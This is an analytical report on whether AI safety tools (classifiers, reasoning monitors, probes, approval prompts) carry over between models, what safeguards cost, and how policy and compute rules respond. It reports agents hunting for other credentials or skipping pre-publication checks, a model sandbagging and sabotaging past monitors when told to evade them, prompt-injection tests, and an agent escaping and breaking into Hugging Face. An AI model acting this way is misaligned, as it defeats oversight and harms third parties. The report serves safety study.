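Most people who change models want a lower price or better answers, not a way around a safeguard, and would gladly keep the protection they had. How much they can keep depends mainly on what each safety tool takes as input. A classifier that reads only text can work with any model that produces text. Reasoning monitors need a model that reasons in readable words. Probes and similar tools read the numbers inside one particular model, so someone has to refit them for each new model.

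### Classifiers that read only text

A text classifier screens the main model's inputs and outputs, as The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* explains. It doesn't need the main model's weights, so a company can in principle replace the main model and keep the classifier.

Many classifiers are harder to move between products than between models, because their developers trained them on a fixed list of harmful categories. A message about fasting for three days may be fine on a religious website but alarming on one for people with eating disorders. Newer classifiers take the operator's rules as input along with the content, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the classifier.

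OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight classifier of this kind. The operator gives it a written policy and a text, and it reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects, and for developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier and can tolerate some delay.

Mistral's Shieldstral is smaller and answers at once. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator supplies an instruction about strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this text encourage self-harm?", and the content. Shieldstral then computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

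s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 higher than z_no, for example, the score is 0.88. By default, any score above 0.5 counts as a violation, but an operator can choose another threshold.

To make the classifier in *Shieldstral* follow unfamiliar rules, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. If a text described an assault but not a kidnapping, for example, the classifier had to answer "yes" when asked about assault and "no" when asked about kidnapping. It therefore had to learn to base its answer on the question rather than on a general sense of what looks bad.

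Calvi and colleagues report F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most harmful items and is usually right when it flags one. Shieldstral averaged 84.9% on text, the same as the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. On rules that were not in Shieldstral's training data, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard. A language model wrote the texts for this second test, so messages from real users may be harder to judge.

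OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which each classifier had to apply several policies to a text and got credit only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built the classifier from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. A classifier that reads rules is easy to move, but a company with a complicated rulebook can't assume it will apply all the rules correctly.

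These scores combine texts from many sources, so they don't show how accuracy changes when a company replaces its main model. Accuracy could fall if the new model phrases dangerous advice more technically or puts it in the middle of a long answer. Mistral lists longer documents as something it is still working on.

Evidence on how well safety classifiers work across languages is uneven. Shieldstral's average includes one set of test texts in 17 languages and another in 28, though Mistral says it is still improving multilingual coverage. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on exam questions in a chat, not on classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version got 84.4% right in French and 60.2% in Yoruba. A classifier that understands Yoruba less well will probably miss more harmful Yoruba messages, but OpenAI did not measure this.

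Neither company's report covers agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to act. Such tasks are harder to judge from text alone, because a command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts. An operator can have a classifier read the agent's commands, but would have to test how well it judges them.

### Monitoring written reasoning

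Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can use a second model to check these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to tamper with a test. They can use the same monitor on another model if that model also reasons in readable text and its host lets the customer see that text.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps in an ordinary language model, or transformer, must pass through the model's written text at some point. A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information inside the stack moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To process a result from the last layers further in the first ones, the model has to write it down as text and read it again. Short reasoning can remain invisible, and the text can be misleading.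 A monitor that reads the text is most useful when a misdeed takes too much planning for the model to do without writing any of it down.

Some designs weaken this link between thinking and writing. A latent reasoning model feeds internal numbers, instead of words, back into itself, so it can take many more steps without writing anything a person can read. Agents that exchanged internal numbers instead of written messages would cause a similar problem.

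A looped transformer is a milder case. It sends each word through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. It can do as many steps in a row as a model with 44 separate layers, but stores far fewer parameters. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. A model with two loops is no more opaque than an ordinary model of the same depth. The concern is that developers might keep adding loops because this adds no parameters, though Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop gained too little to justify the extra computing.

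Other developers try to save time by having a model write many words at once. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several rounds. Because the words needn't appear in reading order, an early sentence may depend on a later one. A monitor designed to follow a plan step by step and stop an agent halfway through would have less information to use. The paper studies small models, with about 8 billion parameters.

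The main case among leading models is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a looped design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited how far it used the technique. That comes close to confirming the report, but Raschka considers the design officially unconfirmed. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would also be true of an ordinary model with twice as many layers. Whether or not Astra is looped, it still writes out its reasoning, so it is not a fully latent reasoning model.

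Monitoring has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded messages in innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

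Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in design, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. If he is right, a customer can't tell whether a monitor will carry over just by checking that the new model reasons in words. Sol and Astra both reason in words, but the monitors missed more on Astra. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit, but has not defined the limit.

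The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls reasoning monitoring "a fragile capability" that developers could easily lose. It recommends that they publish standard tests of how clear and faithful a model's reasoning is, and avoid training the reasoning to look good. Such training could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning without making its actions safer.

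Buyers would also benefit from knowing how much reasoning a design can do in private. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this, based on work at Google DeepMind. It roughly counts the computing steps a model can perform in a row without writing anything readable. Redwood's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests stating the result as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model, so that companies can be compared without publishing their designs. It also calls for independent evaluators to verify the figures, including those for strong models that companies use only internally.

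A monitor should also check the model's actions. Even if the reasoning became unreadable, a log would still contain the commands an agent ran and the messages it sent. Redwood argues that monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions support each other, because a model that could reason in private would have more opportunity to plan actions that look innocent.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

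As a model processes a word, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Researchers have found that concepts often correspond to directions in the space of possible hidden states, much as "north-east" is a direction on a map. Three kinds of tool use these directions.

A probe detects a concept by multiplying each number in a model's hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. A high total suggests that the concept is present. For example, a developer might build a probe to detect when a model is stating something false.

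A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's hidden state to push the model towards a concept, such as admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Developers usually find the vector by averaging the hidden states separately for texts with and without the concept, then subtracting one average from the other.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each whole hidden state from a few of them. People can look at which texts activate a feature and try to give it a name, such as "legal language" or "French".

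All three have to be refitted because two models don't use the same numbers to represent the same things. Two surveyors could map the same town accurately using different starting points, units and axis directions, but "300 units along the first axis" would then be a different place on each map. Between models, the difference in scale alone can be very large. In the layers examined in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), the average variance of the numbers was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Models can also have hidden states of different lengths, so that a probe built for one can't be applied to the other.

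### Experiments on moving these tools

Researchers can move a probe or vector if they first learn how to translate one model's hidden states into another's. Sadeghi and Becker did this with three open-weight models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted a linear map, which predicts the hidden state of model B from that of model A:

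h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

A steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so they multiplied it by M to get the corresponding change in B. To use A's probe on B, one instead translates B's hidden state, h_B, back into A's numbers with a second map, N, and then applies the probe's weights, w. The score is w·(N h_B), which equals (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the carried probe is Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, in all six directions between the models. Probes carried to another model kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of probes made for that model. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of vectors made for that model. They did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

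The probe figures are a reason for caution, because a modest drop in performance can mean many more errors. Performance here is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing gets 50%. The models' own probes reached 96–98%. If a probe at 97% loses 15% of its above-chance performance, it falls to 90%, and the share of pairs it ranks wrongly rises from 3% to 10%. A safety monitor that checks millions of messages could make several times as many errors after its probe is moved to another model.

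In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "unknown" to factual questions. Steering each model with its own vector made it admit ignorance more often on questions where it had given unstable wrong answers, by 44 percentage points for Llama, 30 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. Llama also lost 7 points of its correct answers. Vectors from another model achieved only 30–79% of the gain, while probes for the same concept kept 89–96% of their performance when transferred.

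They also found that the best probe for a concept is not the best steering vector, even within one model. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between the two averages did. A developer who moves a good probe to a new model must therefore still find and test the steering vector separately.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a more restricted map, a rotation fitted to some of the concepts that two models share and then used to steer the second model towards concepts left out of the fitting. If a rotation is enough for this, the models arrange their concepts in roughly the same pattern and differ mainly in the direction of their axes.

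Moving a sparse autoencoder is harder because its thousands of features all have to work together. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved autoencoders between smaller and larger models of the same family. Autoencoders moved from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one failed to account for 21–42% of the variation in the hidden states. They were better than random but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model.

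The transferred autoencoder was still a good starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training one on a larger Pythia model, it reached a high standard with 30–50% less computing than one trained from scratch. They also tested steering vectors that made a model answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. An average score would have hidden those failures, so a company would have to check each language its customers use.

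Sadeghi and Becker, and Chen and colleagues, used only models that write one word at a time. There is much less evidence on whether safety tools transfer between these models and those that write many words at once, and it is discouraging. Shnaidman and colleagues found that steering directions from a masked diffusion model did not reliably work in a standard one. The tests of simple concepts such as sentiment also provide little evidence about deception, especially by a model whose training has taught it to avoid detection.

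### Replacing a hosted model with a cheaper open one

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a hosted model to answer customers' emails. The model can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $100, but an employee must approve larger ones. The shop then moves to an open-weight model on rented servers to save money.

| Protection | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, past test cases and logs | Keep | They belong to the shop |
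| Refund limit, restricted access and employee approval | Keep, then test | The harness enforces them, but the new model may use tools differently |
| The shop's own text classifier | Keep, then retest | It reads only text, but the new model writes differently |
| Reasoning monitor | Retest, perhaps adjust | The new model may write less of its reasoning down |
| Built-in refusals | Retest, perhaps supplement | They come from the new model's developer |
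| The old provider's classifiers and account monitoring | Rebuild | They stay on the provider's servers |
| Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders | Refit or build | They depend on the model's hidden states |

Rebuilding the provider's safeguards is the easiest task to overlook, because the shop may never have known what the provider was blocking. The shop could replace them with Shieldstral, but it would have to run Shieldstral itself, since Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that Mistral does not host it. The shop would also need someone to watch for new jailbreaks and respond to alarms, which used to be the provider's job.

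The shop probably had no probes of its own, because customers of a hosted model usually can't see its hidden states. It can build probes for the open model, which gives a careful operator another way to protect itself if it has the staff to use them.

Limits on what an agent can do carry over best to another model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), auditability and human oversight. For example, a payment system that rejects refunds above $100 without an employee's approval will reject them whichever model submits them. Another principle, validated deployment, must be applied again to each new model.

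To retest the classifier, the shop could run both models on the same old emails, along with some that staff write to provoke harmful answers. Suppose it collects 200 harmful answers from each model, and the classifier catches 190 of the old model's but only 160 of the new one's. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 might let it catch 190 of the new model's too, but it would also block more honest customers. If too many of them complain, the shop may have to rewrite the question it gives the classifier or train it on examples from the new model.

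### What would show that a tool is portable

A portable tool should protect a new model about as well as a tool made for that model, and cost less. To test this, researchers could choose all the tool's settings using one model, then try it unchanged on several others, including at least one with a different design. They should report how many harmful cases the tool misses at a given rate of false alarms, because an average score can hide a large change in misses. They also need enough cases, since a tool that catches all 300 harmful outputs in a test could still miss about 1% in use.

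For classifiers, the most useful experiment would be to give several models the same harmful agent tasks in several languages and have one classifier judge all the logs. The classifier would be portable if it missed a similar share of each model's harmful actions.

A reasoning monitor needs to be tested on a model that has a reason to hide something, since the model may then behave differently. Redwood suggests giving the model a main task and a secret harmful one, then checking whether the monitor detects the harmful task. Testers would first ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the request, and finally fine-tune the model to conceal its intentions. A monitor that still caught a new model after this fine-tuning would be much more convincing than one tested only on cooperative reasoning.

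Probes and steering vectors carried over from another model should be compared with ones built for the new model. Sadeghi and Becker calculated each of their directions in a single step from labelled examples, so a developer who has those examples gains little by reusing an old probe. Sparse autoencoders take much more training, so the savings that Chen and colleagues measured could be worthwhile. Reusing a probe may also make sense when examples are scarce. If a developer has only five recorded cases of a model sabotaging its own safety tests, all from the previous model, an old probe that keeps 85% of its performance on the new model could be the best one available.

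## Whether speed and price push safety measures aside

A safety measure can cause delays, cost money, limit what a model can do or block work. An approval prompt makes a programmer wait, and a classifier uses extra computing power. A model that refuses virology questions is less useful to a virologist. A company that halts training to secure its servers leaves its researchers with less to do. To avoid these problems, users can turn a measure off, AI agents can find a way around it, and developers can weaken it to keep up with a rival.

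### What classifiers and monitoring cost

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on many harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and blocked about 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks limited the system's practical use.

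OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents has a similar overhead, adding an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the overhead as a fifth of the machine, but a 20% addition is a sixth of the total (20 units out of 120), and it applies only to the machines that run monitored work.

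Work held up by safety measures may cost a company more than computing does. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements.

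### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. If checking each request takes 20 seconds, 100 requests take 33 minutes, and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

In practice, users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to some questions than to others. (They may also reject a safe plan because they want the job done differently.)

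Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the drop suggests that each additional prompt makes the next one less useful.

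Many users turn off Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some of these commands automatically, and the rules were often broad enough to allow nearly anything.

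### Automatic approval

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, lets a classifier decide instead of the user. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. The classifier examines most other actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions the first stage flagged, which keeps the cost down. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

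| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data-theft attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 17, and the two stages together would block about one. Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to "clean up old branches". That figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

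Anthropic tested auto mode on the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while human reviewers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026.

Results from other tests are more mixed. The safety lab Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. This second-hand account is weak evidence about everyday use, but it suggests that auto mode is much better at stopping obvious dangers than ambiguous ones.

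Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of the 720 attacks worked on any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks worked with permission checks off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automatic approval, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer checked its actions.

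Auto mode is faster and safer for users who had stopped reading prompts or turned them off. It may be less safe for someone who read every command carefully, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent trying to finish a task can also treat a safety measure as an obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent failed to log in and searched the computer for other credentials. In another, an agent failed a check before publishing software and tried again with an option that skipped it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further cases of agents getting around restrictions instead of stopping.

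Developers therefore need limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

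OpenAI's experience shows the risk of saving on monitoring. Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened, so a new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a faulty network setting, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

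### Whether safeguards make a model too expensive

A developer that pays for strong safeguards has to charge more or earn less, and customers may prefer a cheaper rival. But the price differences between models are much larger than the published costs of classifiers. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Even if the Claude price included a 23.7% surcharge for safeguards, equal to the cost of Anthropic's first classifiers, the task would still cost $12.26 without it, twice as much as with GLM-5.2.

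Low prices can draw people to models with fewer safeguards, but the lack of safeguards explains little of the price difference. If a developer removed its classifiers to win back these customers, it would lose the protection and its model would still be more expensive. Customers more plausibly leave because safeguards block their requests. A security tester whose requests are blocked, for example, is paying for a model that doesn't do the work.

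Delay is harder for a developer to absorb. Six weeks of extra safety work would use up about a third of a four-month lead over the best open-weight model, and competitors with hosted models may be less than four months behind.

### What company policies say about less careful rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The policies differ on what each company may do if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

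OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says that in such a case the company could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. A separate passage lists the risk from other companies' models as a factor in deciding whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, but does not repeat these conditions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

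Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has fewer conditions. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. According to the policy, if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google DeepMind to disclose that it has relied on this reasoning or to remain stricter than its rivals.

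Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause that lowers its safeguards in response to a rival. It separates Anthropic's plans, which apply regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans include keeping classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers.

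The policy also contains commitments for three situations involving competitors. If Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. None of these commitments applies when a rival is equally capable and less careful, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover.

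GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

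### Realism or a shared decline

The first argument for such flexibility concerns marginal risk. When a good substitute exists, a strict safeguard is less useful but costs its developer just as much. A careful company that stops while others continue may also lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic warns in its policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Supporters can also argue that a published rule is better than an absolute promise that a company abandons under pressure, because outsiders can check whether the company followed the rule.

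The opposing argument is that each company can cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own. Suppose three developers' safeguards have strengths of 10, 8 and 6 on an invented scale, and all three adopt OpenAI's rule. The first two may then drop to just above 6. The third can't use the rule because no competitor has weaker safeguards, so the decline stops there. But if a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards of strength 2, all three may drop to just above 2.

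That newcomer can be an open-weight model. Once someone has removed its refusals, almost any working safeguard on a hosted model is more protective than what remains. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival then restricts it very little, and the main restriction is its other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully.

If OpenAI applied that condition strictly, it would often have to keep its safeguards, because removing them would add the harm done by people who would misuse its model but never switch to a substitute. Google DeepMind overlooks these people if it infers a low marginal risk merely because a similar, weakly guarded model exists.

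It matters who judges the risk, because a company under commercial pressure has an interest in concluding that a weaker safeguard adds little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several improvements to DeepMind's policy but objects that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

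The companies want common rules. Google DeepMind's policy says that some measures have much less value to society unless the industry adopts them broadly, and Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge developers' safety arguments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage.

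### Safeguards that became cheaper or helped sell the product

Safeguards can use less computing without becoming weaker. Cunningham and colleagues combined ordinary classifiers with probes, which need little extra computing because they use numbers the main model has already computed. They report that their system needed one fortieth of the computing of their baseline, a classifier that reads the question and answer together. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, no single attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. One drawback is that the probes have to be refitted when the main model changes.

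Auto mode is a safeguard that also helps sell Claude Code. It lets the agent work longer without interruption, which makes it more useful for large tasks. Anthropic reports that users who adopted auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive users may have adopted it first. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens used by auto mode's classifier. Gusto, a customer Anthropic names, adopted auto mode because frequent permission prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

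Some developers have also delayed work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

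These decisions count against the view that competition always makes developers choose speed. They are weaker evidence about what less successful companies would do, since a leading developer can more easily absorb a six-week delay. OpenAI's pauses in August also followed an embarrassing security failure, which gave it reasons to slow down that other companies might not have.

### How to test the effect of cost

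To study approval prompts, researchers could randomly assign developers at several companies to manual approval, automatic approval or no approval, and follow them for some months on their own projects. They should count harmful actions, completed work and the number of people who switch to another mode. Anthropic has compared real sessions. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the comparison can't show whether the mode caused the difference.

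A provider could find out why customers leave by separately varying price, response time and the rate of false alarms for randomly chosen customers, changing the false alarm rate only on low-risk subjects. If a 20% price rise drives away few customers and a small increase in wrongly blocked requests drives away many, the provider should spend more on accurate classifiers.

The release of GLM-5.3 can be used to test the clauses about rivals. The model is much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. If companies lower their standards in response to weakly guarded competitors, their hacking safeguards should therefore have weakened more since August 2026 than their biology safeguards. To check this, outside testers would have to run the same attacks on successive models, because a drop in refusals may only mean that a classifier has become more accurate. Companies could help by announcing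 every reduction they make because of a rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, and by giving evidence that overall risk did not rise.

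## Whether control of chips and training compute closes the gap

A developer worried about less careful rivals would benefit from a rule that applied to all developers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers, so governments could intervene before anyone has a model to download or copy. They can attach legal duties to large training runs and restrict who gets the chips.

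### Laws triggered by training compute

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as a multiplication. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model and deal with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not postpone them, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

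California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold with revenues over $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic harm and a report on each new model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The federal government no longer requires reports of training runs above 10^26 operations, because it revoked the order that required them.

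Neither law limits how much computing a developer may use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a much stricter plan. It would have states ban training above a threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He would act before a model is trained because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

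Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's compute threshold within months. The European Commission must update the threshold when necessary but had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would spare developers of unremarkable models, while a lower one would catch developers who get strong results with little compute, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted after DeepSeek's success. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as equally risky, but it must first learn what the model can do.

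These laws barely constrain modified copies. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the EU generally presumes that a modified model is a new one, with a new responsible provider, if the change took more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of that compute (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, so someone who did the same and uploaded the result would almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold.

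### Getting the same ability from less training

Toner's observation that any fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce is the main problem for a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will drop below a threshold T after

ln(C/T) / ln(r) years.

If training a model to have some ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that requirement falls threefold each year, it will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, years.

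The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and Anson Ho, who helped produce it, now has a best guess of tenfold a year. He gives that figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter that presents his personal view, and puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, based on tracking the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of ability.

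| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Estimate from 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year |
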